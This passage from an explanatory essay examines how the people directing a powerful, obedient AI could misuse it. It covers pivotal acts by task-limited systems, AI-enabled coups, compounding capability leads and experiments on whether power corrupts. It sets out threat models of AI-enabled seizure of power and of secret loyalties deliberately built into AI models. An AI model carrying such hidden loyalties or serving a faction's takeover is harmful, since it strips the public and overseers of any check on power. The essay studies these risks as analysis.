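# Corruption and self-interest among the people who control decisive AI

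## Why would the people directing powerful AI be a point of failure?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the writing on catastrophe from advanced AI concerns failures of alignment, in which a system pursues goals that nobody gave it and people lose control of it. A smaller body of work starts from the opposite case, in which the system carries out every order faithfully. What happens to the rest of the world then depends on the system's directors, the people who give the orders. They may be company leaders, government officials or committee members, and they can fail even when the technology works.

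The people directing a powerful AI matter under any arrangement, but one family of plans depends almost entirely on them. In these plans, a small group builds an AI that does only limited jobs, gives it a series of them, and uses the results to change the world's situation permanently, typically by making sure that nobody else can build a dangerous AI. This approach is technically attractive because the AI stops after each job, so the developers have to get only that job right. If they instead gave an AI a broad goal of its own, such as making the future go well, they would have to state that goal correctly on the first attempt, because they may never get a chance to correct a system that acts on its own judgement for decades.

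### Limited jobs and an unlimited purpose

The AI in these plans is task-limited, meaning that it completes a bounded task somebody gives it and then stops, with no wider goals of its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in a wiki on alignment, calls such a system a task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do). It defines a task-based AGI as one that follows orders from people, each of which can be completed with limited effort and resources. "Cure this patient's infection" is a task in this sense, but "make people healthy" is not, because more effort would always achieve a little more of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that follows limited orders a Genie, and one that pursues long-term goals on its own a Sovereign.

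A Genie may be easier to make safe because it can check with its user before it starts and while it works, provided it recognises ambiguities. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives another reason: a task that needs only limited space, time and effort can be finished for good. The same entry records a growing interest in sponsoring technical work on such systems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early alignment research.

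The group wants to use its Genie to perform a pivotal act, a single action that greatly and lastingly changes humanity's prospects. The usual example is preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. According to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread after 2020 among people who mostly picked it up from context. The post quotes the original definition, actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". This definition is deliberately strict. Arbital's *Pivotal act* describes a grant-seeker who argues that AI causes unemployment, that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostile countries will find it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Such a chain gives unemployment some small effect on the far future, not a game-changing one.

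The original definition includes the word "positive," but an AI that can bring about a large and lasting improvement can usually also do large and lasting harm, and the people directing it choose which it does.

In a hypothetical case, twelve people run the leading AI company and have a task-limited system far ahead of any other. Over a year, they give it five jobs.

1. Find the security holes in the company's own network, write the repairs, and stop.
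2. From records of electricity use, satellite pictures and chip shipments, draw up a list of the places where somebody could train an advanced AI.
3. Write a program that halts large training runs and leaves every other use of the machines alone. Test it in a sealed laboratory.
4. Install that program at the sites on the attached list, damage nothing else, report, and stop.
5. For two years, check applications for exemption against the attached criteria and grant those that meet them.

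Each of the five jobs has an end, and each would pass the checks a careful engineer might make, because the system kept within its limits, asked when it was unsure, and stopped when it had finished. Any company might order the first job, and a government inspectorate might well order the second. But after the fifth, nobody on Earth can train an advanced AI without the consent of twelve people. That is a pivotal act, though it appears in none of the five orders.

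The directors could write the two attachments in different ways. In one version, the list of sites includes the company's own, and the exemption criteria are safety tests that an international body wrote. In another, the list omits the sites of the company and two friendly governments, and the criteria concern who owns the applicant and what the owner has said publicly about the company. The AI behaves identically in both versions. An alignment researcher who examined the system would find no difference, because only the attachments differ.

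A Genie asks its directors for clarification when an order is unclear. This safety feature does not protect against the directors' self-interest, and it may even add to their influence. If the system cannot tell whether a university's computing centre belongs on the list, for example, the directors decide, and each such question gives them another chance to put their own purposes into the work. The definition limits the effort spent on each order, but not the number of orders the directors may give or their combined effect.

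A system clever enough to do these jobs may also be clever enough to see where they lead, and a developer could build it to decline them. But a system that judges the overall purpose of its orders, and acts on that judgment against its users, has some of the wider goals that the limits on its tasks were meant to exclude. A designer therefore has to balance the system's ability to refuse against those limits, and the more strictly the system is limited to its tasks, the more the outcome depends on the people directing it.

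Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that the group could get by with a weaker AI that does the one useful thing and little else. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval his observation that nobody in the field has named an act that is weak enough for the AI behind it to be passively safe, strong enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and still beyond what people could do today without AI. The post favours reaching the same outcome through a process spread over many institutions, arguing that a single laboratory planning to act alone would create more dangerous relations between laboratories and armed forces. It concedes that the distributed route requires solving many coordination problems, and that humanity may not solve them.

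If Yudkowsky is right, any power great enough to carry out a pivotal act is also general enough to be used for other things. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power, following the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Decisive capability is the extreme case, where AI is so capable that whoever directs it could overcome all rivals and opponents. A group that can stop every other AI project in the world, including those of nuclear-armed states, has decisive capability or something close to it, and could use it for any purpose.

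A well-meaning version of the plan therefore needs a last step, the handover, in which the directors give up their special power to a wider or more legitimate process. In the invented case, the handover would happen only if the twelve decided on it. The AI would carry out an order to hand over as readily as it carried out the other five orders, but it would not start the handover without one.

### The people whom rulers have needed

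Groups of twelve have wanted to rule countries before, but they have always been too few to do the work themselves. They need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce the goods that pay for everything else, and all of these people can refuse, go slow or leave. This is one reason why power is still fairly widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. The world is still very unequal, though, and *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people living in countries without free and fair elections at almost six billion.

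*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI might change this. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, explained the reasoning in *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk. The reasoning starts with ordinary coups because they show where a coup depends on human cooperation.

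In a military coup, people inside the armed forces, most often very senior officers, seize power abruptly and illegally. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh, who argued in *Seizing Power* that the plotters' main task is to create a shared expectation of success. Few soldiers want to kill civilians or fellow soldiers, so in a crisis most try to be on the winning side. Before the coup they may all hate the government and still obey it, because each expects the others to obey and to arrest anyone who does not. To change that expectation, the plotters take the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They also occupy a few important buildings to make the announcement more believable. When nobody contradicts it, soldiers come to expect the coup to succeed. Plotters often use the same approach with the top commanders, calling them into a room and telling them that all of them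 have already agreed, and nobody objects.

Filan found it odd that a third of an army could win a coup against the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that it could not if the two thirds knew they were all on the same side, but usually they do not know. A tenth of the army that moves fast and looks like the winner may get the rest to go along, even though they would have preferred the old government, because it has become dangerous for soldiers to find out what their comrades think.

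So the human check was never very reliable, since soldiers sometimes obeyed bad orders. But coup plotters had to bluff, and the bluff could fail. Even if they took power, they still needed the country to function afterwards. Discontent could reach soldiers through their families and neighbours, and an economy runs badly when much of the population no longer wants to take part. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent with a military government spread so widely that the regime handed power back to a more democratic one.

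An executive coup (also called a self-coup) is slower. A lawful head of government fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes checks one by one until nothing of the old order is left, though it is hard to date when that happens. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Opponents even jailed the head of state for a time along the way. Hungary is a more recent case of this gradual removal of checks. Historically, established democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups noticeably less well.

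Davidson expects AI to weaken the human check in stages, starting with the political struggle. An executive coup takes years of manoeuvring between a leader and the opposition. A leader who had very capable AI, and could keep equally capable AI from the opposition, would have an advantage in planning and strategy throughout.

A leader today who wants to do something ugly needs officials to carry it out. These officials have their own moral standards, and they usually joined the leader's cause because of some broader set of ideas. The leader therefore has to justify the act in terms they can accept, which limits how openly anyone can grab power. An AI system that drafts the orders, runs the surveillance and processes the files would follow instructions far more readily, so the leader would have correspondingly less need to hold a coalition together.

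The last stage is the armed forces. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another, and President Trump has met with some resistance from the military after seeking its help against protests. A head of state could expect very little help from such an army in a coup. If machines could fully replace soldiers, this protection might no longer hold, because the army's loyalty would depend on how someone chose to design them. Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under present law to program them to obey only the commander-in-chief.

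Filan and Davidson disagreed about how much of the force a plotter would have to control in this way. Filan suggested that a large and varied population of AI systems might be about as hard to capture as a population of people. Davidson argued that 10% of the systems would be enough if they were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's argument without the uncertainty. A plotter who relies on soldiers has to guess how many will follow and how many will stand aside, but one who has set the loyalties of the machines already knows.

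Automation also weakens the part of the check that worked in Ghana, citizens' power to withdraw their cooperation. A government whose farms, ports, power stations and offices run on AI labour would lose little if its citizens stopped cooperating. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that states, economies and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has much less reason to give its citizens a voice than one funded by taxes on their work. The paper argues that people could lose influence without anyone seizing power or intending harm, because competition alone pushes decision-makers to replace people with machines, and those who resist lose ground to those who do not. The check on directors could therefore already be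 weak by the time they need restraining.

History can test only half of this argument about mechanisms. The record of coups supports the claim that rulers have depended on other people's cooperation. The claim that machines will end that dependence holds only if they become good enough to take over whole occupations, including soldiering, and their owners configure them to obey unconditionally. If AI replaces only some people, those who remain can still refuse to cooperate, and their work may be essential.

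Still, the invented case shows how far the change could go before any robot soldier appears. To do the same five jobs with people, the twelve directors would have needed thousands of engineers, analysts, intelligence officers and lawyers in dozens of countries. Many of them would have asked what the work was for. Some would have resigned, and at least one would very likely have talked to a newspaper.

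### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

None of this would matter much if every group had AI of about the same quality, because each could use its own systems to hold off the others. In the June 2026 essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra noted that the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and explained why that might not last.

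A developer's lead in capability is its lead in time multiplied by the speed of progress, so a lead of a few months can become large if AI speeds up research. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is three months behind while research moves at its ordinary speed. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to do the research, and progress becomes ten times faster. In the three months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes thirty months of ordinary progress. The rival then speeds up too, but it is now thirty months of progress behind, even though it is still three months behind on the calendar. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in progress keeps growing.

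Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months, around the time AI matches people at AI research, would quickly have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The size of the gap depends heavily on takeoff speed, the rate at which AI improves once it is doing much of the work of improving AI. The multiplication also leaves out factors that make a smaller gap more likely, though they don't rule out a large one. Rivals can steal a model, hire away the people who know how it works or copy a published method, and research that has to wait for experiments on scarce chips may not go ten times faster however many AI researchers there are.

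Cotra argues that a large lead in AI can give its holder power over a state because defence against AI increasingly requires AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI has become so good at discovering flaws in important software that developers already rely on it to find and fix them quickly enough. Defending against fraud at machine speed, highly persuasive propaganda and drones that can hunt down a person anywhere may require AI too. If one company's systems are far ahead of all others, only that company's systems will be good enough for these defences.

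The company could then sell its best systems to the government or keep them. If it sells them, the police and the armed forces would come to depend on a single supplier. If those systems are loyal to the company's values or its chief executive's orders, Cotra says, the result would be like a government in the hands of foreign double agents. If the company keeps them, it alone would have an enormous supply of superhuman labour, which it might use to develop weapons that could threaten even the United States military. Cotra stresses that the situation would be precarious even if alignment were not a problem. In the invented case, the twelve directors could gain decisive capability within a few months without having planned to, just by being slightly ahead at the right moment.

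Linch, a reader commenting on the essay, thought a different outcome much more likely, in which the government partly or fully takes over the AI companies and the executive branch ends up deciding what the most advanced systems are for. Government officials would then direct the AI, and Linch expected this to have its own problems of concentrated power.

### How likely is it?

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter carried *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus. The piece puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 percentage points of that. Heads of government play a part in most of the total. Two routes contribute more than any others: in one, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's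 leader teams up with a top AI company.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both assumptions holding would get only about 11 or 12 percentage points of risk from this source, and would have to assess the risk in all other cases separately. The alignment assumption makes the estimate especially relevant to the people directing AI, because it excludes the risk from misaligned systems.

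nonplus openly says that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. It would be a mistake to treat 23% as a measurement, or to make anything of the difference between 23% and, say, 15% or 35%. The figures are more useful for comparing routes, because readers can examine the reason behind the comparison.

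This is because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government who wants more power starts without that obstacle. This also explains why a democratic leader and an AI company might become partners, since each has what the other lacks. The company has the AI, and the leader has lawful authority, command of the armed forces and the ability to call off the regulators. The 8% therefore understates the part that company leaders might play, since they are also involved in the partnership route.

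Cotra and nonplus are compatible but differ in emphasis, mostly on how quickly and secretly a company's lead might grow. If the lead grows over several years, in view of the company's customers, the government has time to notice and act, and the low figure for companies acting alone looks reasonable. If most of the growth happens within a few months, in systems the company uses only internally, officials may not know what they are facing until they already depend on the company for their own defence. Believing that fast, hidden growth is likely is a reason to move some of the probability from governments to companies.

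On either view, the directors are a very small group. In most of the routes nonplus considers likely, the group includes someone who came to power through politics, so evidence about presidents and ministers is at least as relevant as evidence about the founders of technology companies.

### Four ways for directors to fail

Suppose such a group holds decisive capability, its AI obeys, and it has announced good aims, including a handover. Things could still go wrong in four ways. Drift occurs when the directors' conduct gradually moves away from their announced aims, whether or not they notice, as when the twelve extend their two-year scheme of exemptions by a year and then by another. Factional capture occurs when one part of the directing group gains control of the whole, perhaps through a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition deliberately put into an AI model to advance a particular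 person's or group's interests. Coercion occurs when outsiders use threats, legal compulsion or leverage to make the directors act against their own judgement. Lock-in occurs when a situation arises that is very hard or impossible to reverse, such as the permanent imposition of the directors' own values, and it can happen even when they sincerely believe those values are the right ones.

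## Does power make people self-interested, or do self-interested people seek it?

All four kinds of failure become more likely if the people in charge put their own interests first, and people have long believed that those in charge usually do. The historian Lord Acton wrote to a bishop in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." If powerful people do behave worse than others, there are two possible explanations. One is Acton's, that power changes the people who hold it. The other is a selection effect, in which people who were already self-interested before they gained power want it more and are better at getting it.

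The remedy depends on the answer. If self-interested people seek power, a company worried about its future directors can look for better people. If power makes people self-interested, better people will eventually become self-interested too, and the company would do more good by limiting what any director can do.

Observing powerful people cannot show whether power made them self-interested or they were so already. If an auditor finds that department heads falsify their expenses twice as often as their staff, promotion may have made them less honest, or the firm may promote less honest people. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by assigning the position at random. In a large enough group, the people who get it will on average be as honest and as ambitious as those who don't. If they then behave differently, by more than chance would explain, the position must be the cause.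 However, this method cannot show who would have sought the position if it had been open to competition.

### Leaders chosen by lot

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran the most careful experiment of this kind, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). To give leaders real power over real money, they used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the others have no say. They treated power as having two parts, the number of people a leader can affect and the number of choices open to the leader (discretion), and varied each separately.

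In the first study, experimenters randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader made a single anonymous decision affecting one or three followers in the same room. The default choice gave the leader 220 points and each follower 190. A prosocial choice gave everyone 210. An antisocial choice added 50 points ($2.80) to the leader's payment and took 60 from the followers in total. Half of the conditions included a fourth, very antisocial choice, which added 150 points ($8.40) for the leader and took 180 from the followers in total. Under both antisocial choices, the followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The instructions never used words like "antisocial".

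Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% probability of choosing an antisocial one. The probability rose to 61% with three followers, to 59% with a fourth option, and to 78% with both. Leaders were randomly assigned to these conditions, so selection cannot explain the increase.

The second study, with 240 students, followed leaders over time and set a norm they could follow or break. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% named the default choice, 16% the prosocial one and 3% the antisocial one. The experimenters announced these results to everyone and then appointed 168 leaders, each of whom made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All leaders began with one follower and three choices. These conditions stayed the same for 96 leaders, while the other 72 received two more followers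 in the second stage and the very antisocial choice in the third.

Among leaders who had not recommended the antisocial choice beforehand, 47% of those with low power never made it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated probability of behaving antisocially in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39% for leaders whose power grew, and stayed between 13% and 15% for the rest. Leaders earned between $35 and $98, with an average of $59, which is a lot for a student to earn in a morning.

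Even among leaders with a single follower and no added power, more than half at least once broke a rule they had endorsed the same day, so a modest amount of unchecked discretion was enough for most of them to break a rule.

### Why honesty did not protect them

Seven weeks before the game, the participants filled in a personality questionnaire that included a scale for honesty. Bendahan and colleagues expected honest people to resist the effect of power. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices in the first stage, but as their power grew, their antisocial choices increased at about the same rate as everyone else's.

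Honest leaders still took somewhat less than dishonest ones at the end. Across all leaders, the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the third. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at first, but the study detected no effect of honesty on how much those choices increased over time. With 168 leaders, it could have missed a modest protective effect. The increase is the worrying part for anyone choosing directors, because a good record in a junior post is mainly evidence of how someone will behave at first.

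The experimenters explain the slope with a small model. Let *x* be how far a leader shifts the payments in his or her own favour, *n* the most that the social norm allows, *L* the leader's basic payment and *g* the gain from each further unit of *x*. The leader's satisfaction is then

U = L + g·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0),

where *c(p)* is the discomfort of each unit taken beyond the norm. Up to *n* there is no discomfort, so the leader takes that much. Past *n*, the leader goes on taking only if *g* is larger than *c(p)*. The model assumes that *c(p)* falls as power *p* rises, so that at some level of power the discomfort no longer outweighs the gain. Power, on this account, works on the person by dulling a feeling that used to hold them back.

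The choices in the experiment fit that account, but they also fit one in which nobody's feelings change. A leader whose guilt about breaking the rule outweighs any gain below about $5, however large the breach, would turn down the antisocial choice at $2.80 and accept the very antisocial one at $8.40. The extra option gave leaders more discretion, but it also offered them more money for breaking the rule. Adding followers raises a similar problem. To keep the ratio of gains to losses constant, the experimenters spread the same total loss over three people, so each follower lost 20 points where a single follower would have lost 60. They acknowledge this, but reply that officials who raid public funds also do a little harm to each of very many people. That is a fair reply, and it applies even more to anyone whose decisions affect billions, but it leaves open whether power changed the leaders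 or only made taking more attractive.

A partial replication makes the temptation account look stronger. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same game with European business students and analysed 149 leaders. The table compares the share of leaders who took an antisocial or very antisocial option with the estimates from the original study.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
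|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 choices | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 choices | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 choices | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 choices | 78% | 47% |

Having more choices again went with taking more, but having more followers made no difference. The second Swiss study points the same way. Leaders took much more after they got the new option, but only slightly more after they got two more followers, and that smaller increase was statistically doubtful (p = .06). It seems that people take more when a more profitable way of taking becomes available. The evidence that ruling over more people makes a leader greedier is weaker.

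Giurge and colleagues did find that followers affected how leaders reasoned. After learning their position but before dividing the money, leaders considered three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient a fatal dose of painkillers, and ranked the considerations that mattered to them. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to general principles of justice and the common good, by six to seven points on a scale where the average was 39. If the result is sound, it is better evidence than the payments that power changes people, because the dilemmas involved no bribe. But it comes from one study, and the link between this change in reasoning and how much leaders actually took appeared in some statistical models and not others.

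### Power as a release

A third possibility, between Acton's view and selection, is that power may leave people's motives unchanged but remove their reasons for hiding them. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) note in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, that the consequences of power are not always bad and that power gives people freedom to express themselves. If so, how people behave in power would depend on the motives they already had.

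DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to test whether the effect of power on self-interest depends on moral identity. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. The apparent reason was that power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation, and the others less alert to it.

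This result is more hopeful than the Swiss one, and the two are hard to reconcile completely. A strong moral identity is different from a high score for honesty, but one would expect them to overlap, and honesty did not visibly protect the Swiss leaders against the effects of growing power. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of being powerful, and part of their evidence comes from a survey, where selection effects are again possible. The Swiss leaders had actual power over money. The Swiss result therefore seems the safer guide to what people do when they can profit by taking from others, while the moral-identity result gives reason to doubt that everyone responds to power in the same way.

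Other experiments fit the idea of release. Giurge and colleagues cite work by Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky, in which power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit and less willing to lie for someone else's. They also cite Handgraaf and colleagues, who found that power made people more self-interested, but that the effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. The rest of humanity would benefit if that held at large scale, but a person who feels responsible for one helpless stranger in a laboratory may not feel the same about a population.

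This research has pursued testosterone further than any other personal characteristic. In the Swiss study, leaders with low and high testosterone both made more antisocial choices as their power grew, but the effect was more than twice as large among those with high levels. Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, examined whether leaders' views of themselves could explain this. They told all participants that they had scored highest on a leadership test. They then told some that they would be the boss of a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate subordinates and divide the reward, and told the others that the group would share control equally. While waiting for the task, which never took place, participants filled in questionnaires on narcissism and on their willingness to misuse power, for example by taking credit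 for a subordinate's ideas.

Bosses with high testosterone reported more entitlement (the sense of deserving special treatment) and more willingness to misuse power, but bosses with low testosterone did not. Grandiosity, the belief that one is better than other people, did not change in either group. If this is right, a newly powerful person's claims to be owed something are a better warning sign than claims to be brilliant.

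The evidence is thin, though. It is uncertain whether the effect of power on entitlement differed with testosterone, because the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .091). The corresponding difference for misuse of power was significant (p = .039), but it was based on questionnaire answers, with nothing at stake. The two studies also support each other less than they first appear to, because they measure high testosterone in incompatible ways. Mead and colleagues compared participants with others of the same sex. Bendahan and colleagues used the absolute level, adjusting for sex. They argue that the other procedure treats a woman who is high for a woman as equivalent to a man who is high for a man, although his level may be several times hers.

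### Findings that did not last

Much of the popular literature on the psychology of power rests on weaker experiments than these. In a typical one, students recall a time when they had power over somebody, or are told they will play a manager, and then answer questions. Sturm and Antonakis object that these methods let participants guess what the study is about and act accordingly. A student who has just written about being in charge may act the way bosses are expected to.

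*Notes on the Psychology of Power*, posted on the forum LessWrong, catalogues many older results. According to the studies it lists, powerful people take more biscuits from a shared plate, fail to see things from other people's point of view, and condemn cheating while cheating more themselves. According to the catalogue, the samples are generally small and the power involved is slight or imaginary. It also flags papers by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data on a large scale. Joris Lammers, Stapel's co-author on the cheating study, has said that the investigating committee cleared all of their joint work on power.

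Power posing is the best-known finding to fail replication outright. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from 42 participants, that holding an expansive posture for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 with 200 participants. People in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and gambling did not change, and Carney later announced that she no longer believed the effect was real. Ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use and leaves people more likely to act on selfish impulses, also fared poorly. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested it on about 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Giurge and colleagues cite ego depletion research as one reason to think self-interest is people's automatic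 tendency.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is probably the most famous demonstration that a position can corrupt ordinary people. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards in how to behave. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. This doesn't refute the experiments with real payments, which were designed to avoid such faults, but it does make a long list of studies finding that power corrupts much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

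### Mayors and diplomats

Public office isn't assigned at random outside the laboratory, but rules such as term limits can approximate an experiment by putting similar people in different positions. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so only those in their first term can run for re-election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to compare first- and second-term mayors and found that those who could run again misappropriated 27% less. With average federal transfers of $2 million per municipality, the difference came to about $55,000.

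Their model says when a corrupt mayor will behave. The mayor can take an amount *r* now, and voters who notice will vote for somebody else. Behaving well secures a second term, worth *μ* in expected takings plus *E* for the pleasure of holding office, discounted by a factor *δ* because it comes later. The mayor stays honest if

r ≤ δ(μ + E).

In the final term the right-hand side is zero, so the corrupt mayor takes whatever is available, even though the mayor's character has not changed.

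Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors steal more because winning twice selects a different kind of person, or because four years in office taught them how. The gap remained when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, when they compared places where the sitting mayor had barely won with places where he or she had barely lost, and when they compared mayors with equal political experience. The gap nearly disappeared in municipalities with local media or a public prosecutor, which is odd if second-term mayors had simply become worse people. Ferraz and Finan concede that they cannot rule out learning altogether.

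The size of the effect has held up less well. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used a language model to extract the findings from 2,197 audit reports, about 185,000 pages, covering 2003 to 2015. Overall, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor. The difference in the share of money involved, the measure behind the 27%, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The original result held for 2003 and 2004, disappeared from 2005 to 2012, and returned strongly from 2013.

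One explanation the paper supports is that prosecutions became more common in the middle years and then declined. A mayor who expects to be prosecuted has a reason to behave in either term, so the prospect of re-election adds little. If so, the disappearance of the effect would be consistent with the original argument that officials respond to the consequences they expect. But this explanation was found after the fact, and the paper also offers another, which is that the Workers' Party recruited new candidates rapidly.

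Until 2002, diplomatic immunity meant that New York City could not make United Nations diplomats pay their parking fines. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over about five years, worth over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats accumulated around 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while Sweden's and Norway's had none. In general, diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption had more. After the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic licence plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

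Both sides of the argument can use this case. Diplomats at some missions in New York obeyed the parking rules year after year when nobody could punish them, so impunity does not corrupt everyone. But enforcement brought nearly all missions into line within a few months, which the norms of most countries had failed to do. Parking illegally is a trivial offence, and a diplomat who blocks a fire hydrant might still refuse a bribe. The comparison between character and consequences as means of control still carries over to the people who control decisive AI.

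Directors who held decisive capability would be in the same position as the diplomat before 2002 or the mayor in a final term, except that no later rule change could bind them without their consent.

### Who seeks power

All of this concerns how power affects whoever holds it. But people compete for power, and Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that the competition favours some of the worst. They focus on four dark traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt combined with boldness and impulsiveness) and sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering). The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree.

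Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all of these traits to an extreme degree. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torture, and Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed and watched the film repeatedly. Such men might have been harmless in obscurity, but narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with power and fame. Still, Althaus and Baumann write only that people with elevated dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders, and they accept that instability and extremist ideology may explain more of the great atrocities than personality does. They also name autocrats who used their power relatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew.

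Modest advantages can produce a strong selection effect because they multiply. If 5% of people have some dangerous trait, and they are three times as likely as others to seek high office and twice as likely to succeed when they try, they will hold 24% of the offices. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find.

*What is malevolence?* (2024), a follow-up to that work, collects the available estimates. A meta-analysis of 16 samples with 11,497 adults put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%, and at 12.9% in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. The overall figure depends heavily on the instrument, and a checklist that emphasises criminal behaviour gives 1.2%. Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder run from 1% to 6.2%, partly because researchers disagree about how much distress or impairment a diagnosis requires. Of more than 37,000 people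 who answered a questionnaire on dark traits, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some of them were surely venting about someone they were angry with, and a single questionnaire item is not a measure of sadism.

If each of the invented AI company's twelve directors had an independent 4.5% chance of being a psychopath by the broader definition, the chance of at least one among them would be about 42%. At the managers' rate it would be about 81%, and at the stricter 1.2% about 14%. In practice the directors' chances would not be independent, because people choose colleagues they get on with, and a high score does not make someone a tyrant. Still, a group of that size cannot safely assume that it includes no psychopaths.

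The most direct evidence about politicians comes from Germany, where candidates for state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of dark traits. Many of the candidates were still seeking a seat, so holding office is unlikely to explain all of this substantial gap. But students are a poor comparison for politicians, who are older and have had different lives. The politicians also rated themselves, on a scale with only six items.

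There are plausible reasons why such people would rise. Narcissists make a good first impression, though it often wears off. *What is malevolence?* describes a study of corporate managers in which those with psychopathic traits got poor reviews from their subordinates but good ratings for communication and strategic thinking, and their superiors sometimes thought highly of them. Breaking rules may also help. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* describes four experiments by van Kleef and colleagues in which people judged someone more powerful after seeing them take coffee from another person's can or put their feet on the table.

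Some traits can also hold people back. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely than others to end up in prison or homeless, so Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but have good self-control. These people rarely come to the attention of courts or clinics, and clever ones can hide their callousness on questionnaires. The prevalence figures are therefore least reliable for the people a company would most want to screen out.

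People with dark traits can also hold sincere ideals. Stalin repeatedly risked imprisonment and death for communism before he had any power to enjoy. *What is malevolence?* notes that some narcissists believe that they alone can save the world and that anyone who opposes them is stupid or immoral. A project that could decide humanity's future would appeal to such a person, who could pass an interview about their motives without lying.

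### From business students to directors of AI

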